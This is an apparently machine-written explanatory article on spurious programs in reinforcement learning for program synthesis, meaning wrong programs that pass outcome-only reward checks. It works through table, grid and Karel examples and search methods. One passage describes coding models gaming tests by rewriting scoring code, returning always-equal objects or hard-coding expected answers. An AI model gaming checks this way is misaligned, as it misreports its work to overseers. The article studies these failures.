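# Spurious programs in reinforcement learning for program synthesis

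## What a spurious program is and why an outcome-only reward pays it

Program synthesis is the automatic writing of computer programs from a description of what they should do, such as a question about a table, an instruction in English or a programming exercise. Many systems learn the task by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and receives a numerical reward for those that succeed. A simple way to compute the reward is to run the finished program and compare its output with the required output. Sometimes a wrong program passes this comparison by accident, and researchers call it a spurious program. Because it earns the same reward as a correct one, training can make the model more likely to write it again.

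Researchers in semantic parsing, the translation of sentences into executable programs, were working on the problem of spurious programs by 2016. *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Execution-based Spurious Program Filtering* (Lee, Kim and Jung, 2023) still called it a longstanding challenge. The problem arose again when AI companies began to train large language models on programming exercises with automatic tests, because those tests also accept some wrong programs.

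### The training loop

Each round of training starts with a task. In *From Language to Programs* (Guu, Pasupat and colleagues, 2017), some tasks use small scenes of people in coloured hats and shirts. One instruction tells the man in the yellow hat to move to the left of the woman in blue. The model being trained is the program generator, called the policy in reinforcement learning. It reads the instruction and writes a program one token (a single symbol of the programming language) at a time. The correct program here is `yellow hasHat blue hasShirt leftOf move`, which finds the person with the yellow hat, finds the person with the blue shirt, takes the place to her left and moves him there. At every step the generator assigns a probability to each possible next token and draws one, so the probability of a whole program is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

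The computer then executes the finished program, z. In semantic parsing, a program's output on a given input is called its denotation. The reward R(z) is 1 if z produces the required output and 0 otherwise. This outcome-only reward gives no credit for the steps. A program with five sensible tokens and a bad one gets 0 if the man ends up in the wrong place, while a program with no sensible step gets 1 if he ends up in the right place.

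Guu and colleagues give a spurious program for this scene, `move(hasShirt(red), 1)`, which moves the person in the red shirt to position 1. It produces the right result because the man in the yellow hat happens to be wearing red and position 1 happens to be beside the woman. A generator that is rewarded for this program learns to connect "man in the yellow hat" with red shirts, and it will move the wrong person in scenes where the colours differ.

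Usually nobody has written down the correct program, so the generator can't be trained to reproduce it, which would be the obvious remedy. Anyone who can read a table can answer a question about it, but only someone who knows the query language can write the matching program. Pasupat and Liang (2016), in *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations*, used WikiTableQuestions, whose training set has 14,152 questions that crowd workers wrote about 1,679 Wikipedia tables. The questions come with answers but no programs. Pasupat and Liang tried to write programs by hand for the first 300 questions and succeeded for 84% of them. They failed on the rest because the tables had odd layouts, the answers were buried in running text or images, or the questions required common knowledge (for instance, that a quarter-final is better than a round of 16).

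For programming exercises, tests take the place of the answer. They are attractive for much the same reasons. Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in automatic reward checks, that the reward takes little compute and needs no human annotation.

### One question, several programs

Pasupat and Liang's running example is a table of an athlete's results and the question "Where did the last 1st place finish occur?"

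| Year | Event | Position | Time | Venue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 400m | 2nd | 47.12 | Hungary |
| 2003 | 400m | 1st | 46.69 | Finland |
| 2005 | 400m | 11th | 46.62 | Germany |
| 2007 | relay | 1st | 182.05 | Thailand |
| 2008 | relay | 7th | 180.32 | China |

The answer is Thailand. A correct program in the query language is `R[Venue].argmax(Position.1st, Index)`. It collects the rows whose position is 1st, picks the one with the highest row number and returns its venue. Replacing `Index` with `Time` gives a program that picks the first-place row with the largest time, which has nothing to do with the question. It still returns Thailand, because the athlete's last win was in a relay and a relay takes longer than a 400-metre race.

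R(z) is 1 for both programs because the reward depends only on the output, and both output "Thailand". Training on this one example, however long, therefore cannot favour the right program over the wrong one through the reward.

A different table separates them. Pasupat and Liang made one by redrawing the entries of each column:

| Year | Event | Position | Time | Venue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | relay | 7th | 46.62 | Finland |
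| 2003 | 400m | 1st | 180.32 | Germany |
| 2005 | relay | 1st | 47.12 | China |
| 2007 | relay | 7th | 182.05 | Hungary |

The last first-place finish is now in China, but the first-place finish with the largest time belongs to Germany. Running a few more programs on both tables gives these outputs.

| What the program returns | First table | Changed table | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venue of the lowest first-place row | Thailand | China | correct |
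| Venue of the first-place row with the latest year | Thailand | China | correct |
| Venue of the first-place row with the largest time | Thailand | Germany | spurious |
| Venue of the earliest relay | Thailand | Finland | spurious |
| Venue of the earliest first-place row | Finland | Germany | inconsistent |

A program is consistent if it gives the required output on the inputs that the reward uses. Here the reward uses the first table, so the top four programs are consistent and the last one is not. A consistent program is correct if it does what the task asks, so it also works on other valid inputs. A spurious program is consistent but not correct. When a reward check accepts a wrong program, the error is called a false positive.

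Consistency is relative to the inputs used for the reward. If training had used both tables, the largest-time program would have been inconsistent and received no reward. Correctness depends on the meaning of the question, and the reward contains no direct information about that. Correctness also depends a little on which inputs count as valid. The two correct programs above agree only when the rows are in order of year. Both count as correct because Pasupat and Liang kept sorted columns sorted when they changed a table. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, found the same difficulty with Python programs, where some failed additional tests only because the test inputs violated the task's conditions.

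Some spurious programs compute something close to what the question asks, and others are absurd. An absurd one from Pasupat and Liang takes the year in the last row, 2008, subtracts 1, and returns the venue for 2007, which is Thailand. *Neural Symbolic Machines* (2016), which describes a parser that answers questions from a large database of facts, gives a closer example, a program that looks up a person's place of birth when the question asks for their place of death. This program is rewarded whenever the person died in the town where they were born.

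*Learning to Generalize from Sparse and Underspecified Rewards* (Agarwal, Liang and colleagues, 2019) uses a medal table in which the United States leads with 10 gold and 12 silver medals, and China has 11 silver. When asked which nation won the most silver, a generator can sort by silver, sort by gold or take the top-ranked country, and all three programs earn a reward of 1. If China had two more silver medals, it would be the right answer, but the programs that sort by gold or take the top-ranked country would still return the United States.

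Agarwal and colleagues call such a reward underspecified because it does not distinguish "between purposeful and accidental success". They also call it sparse because only a few of the possible programs earn any reward. The same problem occurs outside databases. In their maze example, an agent that cannot see the maze receives the command "Right Up Up Right" and earns a reward for reaching the goal. It can also get there by going up, right, right and up, or by a detour that begins with a step to the left, but neither route follows the command. *Learning to Generalize from Sparse and Underspecified Rewards* (Agarwal and Norouzi, 2019), a shorter account of the work, explains that an agent that learns such routes will probably fail on new instructions.

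### From reward to training

Two of the four methods that recur in research on this problem are REINFORCE and maximum marginal likelihood (MML). REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, samples programs from the generator, runs them and raises the probability of those that earned reward. MML treats the program as an unobserved step between the question and the answer, and adjusts the generator to raise the logarithm of the total probability of all consistent programs for each example.

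There are too many possible programs to compute that total exactly, so MML usually uses beam search. Beam search builds programs token by token and keeps only a fixed number of the highest-scoring partial programs at each step.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a newer algorithm from DeepSeek, is a common choice for language models. It samples several programs for the same task and scores each against the group's average reward. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the model as becoming "more like the answers marked as correct and less like the others". A wrong program that passes the check is also marked as correct. Gupta and Joshi's mathematical analysis of GRPO holds for any reward of 0 or 1, so they conclude that GRPO amplifies whatever the check accepts, including these false positives.

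### What the term leaves out

Having several consistent programs is not in itself a problem. The top two programs in the table of outputs reach the answer "China" in different ways, and the reward should treat them alike. Comparing each program's text with a single reference solution would wrongly mark one of them as incorrect.

A coding model with access to the test files can tamper with the tests instead of passing them by luck. It can rewrite the scoring code, return an object that Python treats as equal to everything so that every comparison succeeds, or copy the expected answers into the program as constants. Zhang, who surveys experiments on these engineered exploits, distinguishes them from natural false positives by their visible structure in the code, whereas a natural false positive reads as an honest attempt that happens to be wrong.

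The border between spurious programs and programs with hard-coded answers is not perfectly sharp. A program with hard-coded answers technically fits the definition of a spurious program, and `move(hasShirt(red), 1)` also contains a constant. But Guu and colleagues' generator received only the instruction and the starting scene as input, so the 1 was a lucky guess rather than a copy of the expected result. A search for suspicious code may catch copied answers, but it would miss a program that sorts by the wrong column, because nothing in that code looks suspicious. Natural false positives have also received less attention than exploits. According to Zhang, they get only a passing mention in the most closely related experiment on exploits, as something that rarely occurs.

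The similar phrase "spurious rewards" belongs to another line of research, in which experimenters deliberately break the link between reward and quality. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) lists the variants as random rewards, rewards for format alone and rewards for incorrect answers. Surprisingly, the Qwen2.5-Math models still improved on standard mathematics benchmarks. To explain this, *Spurious Rewards Paradox* proposes that the training activates memorised answers. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), which assigned rewards by coin toss, instead proposes that the prompt already elicits useful behaviour and that some of the random updates reinforce it.

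A spurious program is wrong but produces the required output, so the check that rewards it is working as designed. If the tests are fixed, the program passes them every time the generator writes it. Zhang therefore describes this as a standing reward for one particular wrong program on one particular task, which does not average out over training as random errors can.

### Where the evidence comes from

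The older experiments train parsers almost from scratch. Guu and colleagues started theirs from random parameters, with pretrained word vectors as the only outside knowledge, and trained it on three small worlds with roughly 3,700 examples each. Such a parser starts without any learned association between words and operations. The programming languages are small and specialised, and in work on tables the reward typically depends on a single table per question. Under these conditions a wrong program can easily produce the right answer by chance, but such programs are also easy to study because researchers can sometimes list every consistent program up to a given length.

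The newer experiments start from language models already trained on a great deal of code. The reward comes from unit tests, which call the program on a chosen input and compare the result with the expected one. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a widely copied reasoning model, describes running answers to competition problems against predefined test cases. Zhang's experiments are far smaller, with models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, 250 basic Python exercises and about three tests per exercise. If one exercise asks for the largest number in a list and all three test lists happen to be in ascending order, a function that returns the last element will pass, for the same kind of reason that the largest time pointed to Thailand in the earlier example.

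DeepSeek's reports differ in tone on how far to trust such tests. *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (2024) warns that some exercises have only a few tests with incomplete coverage, which makes a plain pass-or-fail reward noisy, so its developers trained a separate model to supply the reward. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, published later the same year, recommends rule-based checks, including test cases, as "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". Both can be true, because a program can pass by accident even when the tests resist manipulation.

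It is not obvious in advance which setting should suffer more from spurious programs. Guu and colleagues expected them to be a more severe problem in a general-purpose language such as Python. Agarwal and colleagues argued that when each task has several input-output pairs, accidental success is a less serious obstacle than finding any successful program at all. Python exercises with unit tests meet both conditions.

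## How many wrong programs give the right output

The number of spurious programs for a task depends on how many wrong programs the generator could write and how likely each one is to produce the required output. A more expressive language or a higher length limit allows more wrong programs. A wrong program is less likely to pass when many outputs are possible or when the reward is based on several inputs.

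### Counting the consistent programs for a table question

Pasupat and Liang set out to find every consistent program, up to a size limit, for each of their table questions. Writing out and running every program is infeasible because the number of programs grows exponentially with size. Beam search limits how many programs are kept, but it can discard a piece that the correct program needs.

Their solution relies on the fact that many programs share a denotation. In the table of the athlete's results, "the lowest first-place row" and "the earliest relay" both pick out the row for 2007. Whatever the rest of the program does with that row, the output will be the same. Pasupat and Liang therefore group partial programs by their output, a method they call dynamic programming on denotations:

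1. The algorithm collects the smallest pieces, such as the value `1st` from the question and the column names from the table.
2. It combines pieces into larger ones, size by size, and executes each result. It files the result in a cell labelled with its type, its size (the number of combining steps) and its denotation. Each cell keeps only one program.
3. At the size limit, the algorithm picks out the cells that hold the required answer, here Thailand. It traces back every combination of cells that leads to them, including combinations whose programs it discarded.
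4. In a second pass it repeats only those combinations, and this time it keeps all the programs.

For example, `argmax(Position.1st, Index)` finds the last first-place row in the table, and `argmin(Event.Relay, Index)` finds the first relay row. Both programs take four steps and return the 2007 row, so they share a cell. A fifth step looks up the venue and returns Thailand. The first pass carries only one of the two programs forward. The second pass recovers both the correct program and the spurious one.

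Discarding programs in the first pass is safe only if the output of every combining rule depends solely on the outputs of its parts. For example, a rule that returned whichever part had the longer program would break the method.

The first pass creates an average of about 153,000 cells per question, of which only about 2,000 matter for the answer. With a limit of seven steps, Pasupat and Liang found an average of about 25,000 consistent programs per question across the whole training set.

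Not all of these consistent programs are wrong. For 252 questions with hand-written programs, Pasupat and Liang counted the consistent programs that behaved like the correct one on altered tables. The mean was about 3,000 per question and the standard deviation was about 8,000, so a few questions must have had far more. The two means come from different sets of questions, so dividing one by the other would not give the share of correct programs.

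Counting distinct behaviours is more informative here than counting program texts. When Pasupat and Liang ran the consistent programs for a question on 30 altered tables, the programs fell into 1,237 groups on average, each with its own pattern of answers. If the question is unambiguous, at most one group should be correct, so more than a thousand groups consist of wrong programs that still give the right answer on the original table.

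### More expressive languages, longer programs

The 25,000 figure depends partly on how the language was designed. Pasupat and Liang removed obviously redundant programs, such as those that take the maximum of a single number, and restricted a few operations. One of these was counting the members of a one-member set, which always gives 1. They report that the number of spurious programs explodes if this operation is allowed.

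A smaller language would have fewer spurious programs, but it would also exclude correct ones. An earlier, more restricted set of rules could produce the hand-written program for 53.5% of the first 200 questions, compared with 76% of the first 300 for the freer rules.

In *Overfitting in Synthesis*, Padhi, Millstein and colleagues (2019) found a similar trade-off in tools that search a given grammar for a program that meets a logical specification. The tools did significantly worse as the grammar became more expressive. The researchers attribute this partly to the larger search and partly to overfitting, and they prove theorems that relate a synthesizer's performance to how expressive its grammar is.

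Much of the growth comes from having several ways to refer to the same person or place. In SCONE, the data set of small worlds that Guu and colleagues used, a program can refer to a person by shirt, by hat, by both or by position. If a scene offers five ways to pick out the right person and four to pick out the right destination, then 20 programs perform that move. A full example describes five actions in a row, and five such moves would give 20⁵, or 3.2 million, programs. Only a few of them refer to people and places the way the sentences do.

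Guu and colleagues found at least 1,600 consistent programs per example on average, and almost all were spurious. This is a lower bound on an average, so a particular example may have fewer. The consistent programs are still a tiny fraction of the language, since the world with the coloured hats and shirts allows more than 10¹⁵ well-formed programs.

*A Mutual Information Maximization Approach for the Spurious Solution Problem* (2021), a paper on question answering, observes that more complex questions tend to have more possible solutions, which makes spurious solutions more likely to affect a model.

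The number of possible programs grows quickly with length, even in a very simple language. Karel is a teaching language in which a program steers a robot around a grid. It has five actions, so there are 5ᴸ programs made of L actions, as Shin, Kant and colleagues (2019) note in *Synthetic Datasets for Neural Program Synthesis*. That is 390,625 programs at length eight. But a left turn followed by a right turn does nothing, so adding such pairs makes a program longer without changing its behavior. Correct and spurious programs can both be padded this way, which is another reason to be careful with raw counts.

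Nguyen and Trinh (2026) measured this kind of duplication while generating grid puzzles for *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*. They started with 89,600 candidate rules, no two with the same syntax. On a fixed set of test grids, 5,705 of them duplicated the behaviour of another rule, and a further 29,423 did so when the authors treated rotations and reflections of the grid as equivalent. These duplicates made up 39% of the candidates.

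### The arithmetic of accidental success

Suppose a wrong program matches the required output on one input with probability p. If the inputs are independent, it matches on all k inputs with probability pᵏ.

Let p be the probability that a wrong program gives the right output. A program unrelated to the meaning of a true-or-false question is right about half the time, so p is about 1/2. If the output is one of 1,000 equally likely values, p is 1/1,000. Out of a million wrong programs tested on one question, about 500,000 would be expected to pass in the first case and 1,000 in the second.

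| Inputs checked (k) | True or false (p = 1/2) | 1,000 possible outputs (p = 1/1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 250,000 | 1 |
| 5 | 31,250 | almost 0 |
| 10 | 977 | almost 0 |
| 20 | 1 | almost 0 |

A single true-or-false check gives almost no evidence about whether an individual program is correct, since a program that guesses has a 1 in 2 chance of passing. Requiring the right verdict on four different images would reduce that chance to 1 in 16. The table questions are not much better than a single true-or-false check, because the reward checks only one table and a program that arbitrarily returns one of the five venues has about a 1 in 5 chance of returning the right one, Thailand.

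The puzzles of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) are at the other extreme. Each gives a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. A grid can have 900 cells in ten colours, so there are 10⁹⁰⁰ possible outputs of that size alone. *Hypothesis Search* (2023), which used GPT-4 to write Python programs for such puzzles, reports a low rate of false positives. Nguyen and Trinh also found that programs checked on the example pairs gave answers with high precision, but they caution that a program can reproduce every example and still fail on the test grid.

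A large output space protects only against programs that hit the right output by luck. *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (2024), a study of ARC solvers, considers an algorithm that tries random Python code. Python can express the solution to every puzzle, but the algorithm is likely to find programs that simply return the example answers. Such programs can be written to fit any number of examples.

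### Why real tests are not independent

The formula pᵏ makes ten checks look almost conclusive. In practice they are much weaker, for several reasons.

Wrong programs differ in how many inputs they fail on. For example, a function meant to return the largest number in a list might start with a running maximum of 0 and replace it whenever it meets a larger number. This works on every list that contains a positive number and fails when all the numbers are negative. If 1 valid input in 100 is an all-negative list, and the tests are a random sample of valid inputs, the function passes ten tests with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%.

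Averaging p over all wrong programs hides the ones that are almost right. Suppose half of the wrong programs give the right output on 99% of inputs and the other half on 1%. The average p is 1/2, and if every wrong program had that p, about 0.1% of them would pass ten tests. In fact about 45% will pass, nearly all from the almost-right half.

Test inputs are also rarely a random sample. If the test writer never thinks of negative numbers, the faulty maximum function passes every test, whether there are three or three hundred.

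*Program Synthesis using Inductive Logic Programming for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2024) describes a program that solves two example pairs with horizontal lines but fails on the test grid, where the lines are vertical. More pairs with horizontal lines would not have exposed the mistake.

The programs aren't a random sample either, because a generator that sees the examples tries to fit them. *CodeARC* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) measured how reliably a good fit indicates a correct program. The researchers took 1,114 Python functions from programming benchmarks, hid the code and showed language models ten input-output pairs for each. The inputs came from GPT-4o, which was told to make them diverse. Each function appeared twice, once with its real name and once with a neutral one, for a total of 2,228 problems.

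They then ran two testing tools that search for an input on which the model's program and the hidden function disagree. For the first program written by OpenAI's o3-mini, the strongest of the 18 models they tried, the results were:

| Result | Problems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fits the ten examples | 1,506 | 67.6% |
| Also survives the search for a disagreement | 866 | 38.9% |
| Fits the examples but disagrees elsewhere | 640 | 28.7% |

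So 42% of the programs that fitted all ten examples were wrong by this standard. The first program from o3-mini failed on 1,362 problems, but it still matched every example in 640 of them (47%). With p = 1/2, the independence formula gives about 0.1%.

The figure of 640 could be too low or too high. No tool can decide in general whether two programs are equivalent, so the testing tools may have missed some wrong programs. They also apply a strict standard for disagreement, so they may have counted some correct programs as wrong. In one run that Wei and colleagues describe, a model had to write a function that checks a list for repeated items. Its first program compared the items pair by pair and fitted the examples. The tools then found a list containing items that Python cannot store in a set. The hidden function crashed on this list, but the model's program did not. The program is wrong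 only if such a list is a valid input.

When Wei and colleagues let o3-mini observe 30 input-output pairs instead of 10, its final success rate rose only from 51.3% to 56.1%. Some of the remaining failures must be problems that the model could not solve at all, but the small gain is also what we would expect if many of the extra examples repeated information from the earlier ones.

Choosing examples to expose particular mistakes helps rule out wrong programs. For each puzzle, Nguyen and Trinh's generator accepts a set of six grid pairs only if every competing rule it checks fails on at least two of them. The competing rules are up to eight of the rules most similar to the puzzle's own, plus every rule that differs from it in one element of syntax. The generator also runs 12 shortcut programs, including one that copies an example output, and rejects the puzzle if any of them solves it. Of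 the 18,635 rules the generator tried, 71% yielded an acceptable puzzle. These checks cover only the competing rules and shortcuts tested, so other wrong programs could still pass.

### Program aliasing and the Karel experiments

Bunel, Hausknecht and colleagues (2018), in *Leveraging Grammar and Reinforcement Learning for Neural Program Synthesis*, applied reinforcement learning to a task with several inputs and no sentence to interpret. The generator receives five pairs of grids showing the robot's world before and after a hidden Karel program runs, and it must write a program that produces the same changes. Karel programs can contain conditions and loops, and the robot can put down and pick up markers.

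Several programs may fit the same input-output pairs, a difficulty that Bunel and colleagues call program aliasing. In their example, one program repeats three actions four times: put down a marker, move, turn left. The robot walks around a small square and leaves a marker on each of its four cells. Another program repeats the same actions while there is no marker under the robot. On an empty grid, the robot makes the same tour and stops when it gets back to its first marker.

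Bunel and colleagues describe both programs as semantically correct because both satisfy the given pair. The programs are not equivalent in general, because if a marker already lies on one of the four cells, the second stops early while the first continues. So if the hidden program was the first, which repeats four times, the second is spurious. Aliasing therefore covers both correct alternatives and spurious programs.

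Bunel and colleagues were concerned that supervised training on a single reference program penalises correct alternatives. They first trained a model this way on about a million randomly generated programs, then continued with reinforcement learning. For every program they kept six grid pairs, chosen so that at least one pair exercised each condition in the program. They gave the generator five pairs and hid the sixth. The reward was 1 if the generated program was right on all six pairs and 0 otherwise. The hidden pair made the reward harder to earn by fitting only the five given pairs.

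They compared plain REINFORCE with a version based on beam search. The beam search version takes the most likely programs it finds, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1 and maximises the expected reward over that set. A further variant encourages diversity by maximising the chance that at least one of several programs from the set succeeds. The last variant also favours programs that finish quickly.

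| Training | Right on all six pairs | Same text as the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 71.91% | 39.94% |
| Plain REINFORCE | 68.39% | 34.74% |
| Beam search | 75.72% | 8.21% |
| Beam search with diversity | 76.20% | 31.25% |
| Beam search with diversity and speed | 77.12% | 32.17% |

These figures are for new tasks, each with its own six pairs. Plain REINFORCE made the model slightly worse, while the beam-search versions improved it by four to five points. All of these methods started from the supervised model because Bunel and colleagues could not get good results from reinforcement learning alone.

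After beam-search training, only 8.21% of the model's answers matched the reference program exactly, while about two thirds passed all six input-output pairs with a different text. These shouldn't be counted as spurious programs, because Bunel and colleagues inspected the output and found that the top candidates for a task had become variations of one program, padded with useless moves such as a left turn followed by a right turn. The training variants that reward diversity or speed restored most of the exact matches.

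Bunel and colleagues do not report how many programs fit the five visible pairs but fail the sixth. Their diversity objective assumes that a correct program can be recognised once it is among the candidates, but they acknowledge that a wrong program may also fit the visible pairs and so not be removed.

Gupta, Christensen and colleagues (2020), who used the same benchmark in *Synthesize, Execute and Debug*, also warn that checking a program on one hidden pair can be imprecise because the test set is small. Their system edits a program until it fits the five visible pairs. This cut the failure rate of Bunel and colleagues' synthesizer, measured on the five visible pairs and the hidden one, from 22.00% to 14.28%, but the share of programs identical to the reference rose by less than one percentage point. Almost all of the new successes were therefore programs whose text differed from the reference,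 and six pairs are too few to show how many of them were equivalent to it.

The source of the grids also matters. Shin and colleagues rebuilt the supervised Karel model, which solved 73.52% of the original test tasks. When they kept the hidden programs but generated new grids with a much wider range of sizes, walls and markers, the success rate fell to 27.9%. The drop shows how much a sixth grid from the same source as the other five can leave out, although it doesn't count spurious programs, because the model may have failed to fit even the visible pairs. If that source rarely puts a marker in the robot's path, the sixth grid will usually fail to separate the two marker programs, as the first five did.

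## How search reaches spurious programs before correct ones

Reward can strengthen a program, even the correct one, only if the generator produces it during training. The order in which the parser finds consistent programs therefore matters, and an untrained parser usually finds a spurious one first.

### Short programs are easier to hit

Guu and colleagues' generator writes each operation after its arguments. In this order, the spurious program for the man in the yellow hat is `red hasShirt 1 move`, which has four tokens. The correct program, `yellow hasHat blue hasShirt leftOf move`, has six.

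Suppose that an untrained generator has ten possible tokens at every step and gives each the same probability.

| Program | Tokens | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| `red hasShirt 1 move` (spurious) | 4 | 10⁻⁴ |
| `yellow hasHat blue hasShirt leftOf move` (correct) | 6 | 10⁻⁶ |

The spurious program is 100 times as likely as the correct one. The ten tokens are a round number for illustration, but Guu and colleagues use an example with the same ratio. They also report that near-uniform choices favoured shorter programs by orders of magnitude in their experiments.

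If the generator draws 32 programs on each visit to this task and learns nothing between visits, after 100 visits it has a 27% chance of having found the spurious program and a 0.3% chance of having found the correct one. Real training visits each example far fewer times. Guu and colleagues split each training example into nine shorter ones of one or two instructions, which gives about 33,000 per world. Their runs converged after about 13,000 updates on eight examples each, so they used an average example only about three times. The parser therefore has to rely heavily on what it learns from other examples.

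Spurious programs also outnumber correct ones. If a task has 1,600 equally likely consistent programs and only four are correct, the first one the generator finds has a 1 in 400 chance of being correct, even if all of them are the same length.

Length makes no difference in some of the earlier examples. The program that picks the first-place row with the largest time is as long as the one that picks the lowest first-place row. Which program the search reaches first then depends on how many wrong alternatives there are and which tokens the generator assigns higher probability early on.

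One possible remedy is to start from a uniform distribution over whole programs instead of over tokens. This would require estimating how many complete programs can be built from each partial one. Guu and colleagues considered this but decided instead to make the search less dependent on its starting point. A uniform start would remove only the length effect and would not change the 1 in 400 figure.

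### The exploration loop

Once the generator has found a spurious program, training makes it easier to find again:

1. The generator writes the spurious program and receives a reward of 1.
2. The update raises the probability of that program.
3. On later visits the generator writes it more often, and each time it earns the reward again.
4. The correct program has not come up, so nothing raises its probability, and it tends to lose ground as the spurious program gains.

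Guu and colleagues summarise this feedback loop as "the rich get richer, and the poor get poorer". The loop would work just as well for a correct program that had an early advantage, but it harms the parser because a spurious program usually has that advantage.

In one of their training examples, the instruction is to move a man in a purple shirt and red hat to the right of a man in a red shirt and yellow hat. After MML training with beam search, the parser assigned 88.7% of its probability to a spurious program that moves the second person in the row to position 2. On new examples, this parser referred to people only by position, never by shirt or hat colour.

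### Sampling compared with beam search

REINFORCE draws its programs independently, so it can draw the same one many times. If one program holds 99% of the probability, there is a 72% chance that all 32 samples will be copies of it, in which case the generator learns nothing about any alternative.

Beam search does not return the same program twice. With a beam of 32, the most probable program takes one place, which leaves 31 for other programs, however small their probability. Guu and colleagues regard this as a key advantage over sampling.

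But the spare places go to the highest-scoring alternatives, which may closely resemble the favourite. In the example with the purple shirt, the next five candidates also moved the second person in the row, to positions 6, 5, 8, 7 and 3. All five were wrong, and none referred to a colour.

Beam search also favors shorter programs. With ten equally likely tokens, as before, and ties broken at random, a beam of 32 keeps 32 of the 100 possible two-token beginnings, then a tenth of the continuations at each later step. A given four-token program stays in the beam with probability 0.32 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.32%. For a six-token program, two more cuts reduce the probability to 0.0032%. The shorter program is therefore 100 times as likely to be found, the same ratio as with sampling.

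*Neural Symbolic Machines* describes a related difficulty at the start of training. With a small beam, all the good programs may drop out, leaving no reward to learn from. A large beam makes training very slow, and the good programs it keeps may barely affect the update because an untrained generator assigns them so little probability.

### Randomized beam search

Guu and colleagues' answer was to add noise to beam search. Their randomized beam search has two settings, the beam size B and a probability ε:

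1. At each step, the algorithm extends every partial program in the beam by every possible next token and ranks the results by probability.
2. It fills the B places of the new beam one at a time. With probability ε it takes a random continuation from those that remain, and otherwise it takes the most probable one.
3. It repeats this until the programs are complete, then executes them to find out which earn reward.

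With B = 32 and ε = 0.15, about five places at each step go to random continuations and the other 27 to the most probable ones.

Guu and colleagues compared this with ordinary beam search on their three small worlds: Alchemy (beakers of coloured chemicals), Tangrams (a row of shapes) and Scene (the people in hats and shirts). The table gives the percentage of test examples in which the parser reached the right final state after five instructions. Each figure is the median of five runs.

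| Search | Beam size | Alchemy | Tangrams | Scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32 | 23.2 | 0.0 | 20.1 |
| Ordinary | 128 | 46.4 | 28.6 | 13.9 |
| Randomized, ε = 0.05 | 32 | 45.5 | 32.5 | 23.0 |
| Randomized, ε = 0.15 | 32 | 48.3 | 34.3 | 33.5 |
| Randomized, ε = 0.25 | 32 | 48.6 | 27.3 | 35.7 |

On Scene, a beam four times as large made the parser worse, while adding a little noise to the small beam raised accuracy from 20.1% to 33.5%. Guu and colleagues don't explain the drop. Perhaps most of the extra programs in the larger beam were spurious. On Alchemy and Tangrams, the larger beam helped a lot, which suggests that the small beam had often found no rewarded programs, correct or spurious.

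With ε = 0.15, the small beam did better than both ordinary beams in all three worlds. The other settings did not always beat them. On Tangrams, for example, ε = 0.25 did slightly worse than the ordinary beam of 128. These figures measure final states, so they are only indirect evidence that the search found more correct programs.

*Policy Shaping and Generalized Update Equations for Semantic Parsing from Denotations* (2018) accepts that the random noise made the problem less severe, but points out that it need not steer the search towards correct programs. A rough calculation supports this. If each of 32 partial programs has ten continuations, a low-ranked continuation has about a 1.6% chance of being kept at random. A correct program that needs to be kept this way twice will be so about once in 4,000 searches, and a low-ranked spurious program has the same chance.

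### Storing the best program found

A generator may find a good program once and then not write it again for a long time, so several systems store successful programs and keep training on them. This preserves rare correct programs, but also spurious ones that succeeded by accident.

*Neural Symbolic Machines* stores one program per question. Its reward is the F1 score, a number from 0 to 1 that reflects how many of the returned answers are right and how many of the right answers the program returned. Training has two phases:

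1. The system searches with a beam of 100 and executes the programs it finds for each question.
2. It records the program with the highest reward so far and prefers the shortest if several are tied.
3. It trains the generator for 20 passes to reproduce the recorded programs, then searches again with the improved generator. This usually settles down after five to eight rounds.
4. For the second phase, it starts a new generator from random parameters and trains it by REINFORCE with a beam of 5. The programs in the beam share 90% of the weight according to their probabilities, and the recorded program receives the other 10% on top of any share it already has.

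In the earlier question about where someone died, the person died in the town where they were born. The program that looks up the place of birth therefore earns the same full reward as the correct one, and it is equally long. The published pseudocode replaces a recorded program only when a new one has a higher reward, so if the search finds the place-of-birth program first, the generator trains on it from then on. The preference for short programs adds another bias, because a short spurious program is chosen over a longer correct one even when the search finds both.

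*Neural Symbolic Machines* acknowledges that the best program found could be spurious and would then fail to generalise to other questions. In the REINFORCE phase, the generator also learns from programs that earn less reward, which helps it distinguish related properties, such as parents and siblings, when they lead to different answers. This training cannot separate birth from death on this question, because both programs earn a reward of 1.

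Storing programs improved results overall. On validation questions, REINFORCE alone reached an average F1 of 47.8%, training on the recorded programs alone reached 60.1%, and combining them reached 67.2%. On the test set of WebQuestionsSP, whose questions are answered from the Freebase database, the full system reached an F1 of 69.0%, compared with 66.8% for the best earlier system trained from answers alone. It answered 59.5% of the test questions exactly.

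The second phase began from random parameters because a generator that continued from the first phase seemed to get stuck and ended up worse. One would expect this if the programs a generator favours early are hard to unlearn, but the experiment doesn't show whether those programs were spurious.

The search also ran in stages. It first allowed only short programs built from one operation, Hop, which follows a relation in the database, such as place of birth. It then allowed longer programs that could also filter the results, but limited Hop to relations that appeared in the best programs of the first stage. Searching in stages raised the average F1 of the best programs from 78.5% to 89.5%, but the second stage could not use Hop on any relation the first had missed.

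For about 20% of the validation questions, the search had found a high-reward program but the generator did not rank it first. *Neural Symbolic Machines* attributes these errors largely to "overfitting or spurious programs" without separating the two, so the figure gives a rough idea of how much spurious programs affect the results.

### Storing every rewarded program

Liang, Norouzi and colleagues (2018) argued in *Memory Augmented Policy Optimization for Program Synthesis and Semantic Parsing* against training equally on every program that earns a high reward. Their example of a spurious program is one that computes 2 + 2 to answer "what is two times two". Their method, MAPO, keeps the rewarded programs for each question in a memory buffer but still weights them by the generator's probabilities.

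Let m be the total probability of the programs in the buffer. The expected reward then splits into two parts:

expected reward = m × (average reward inside the buffer) + (1 − m) × (average reward outside it)

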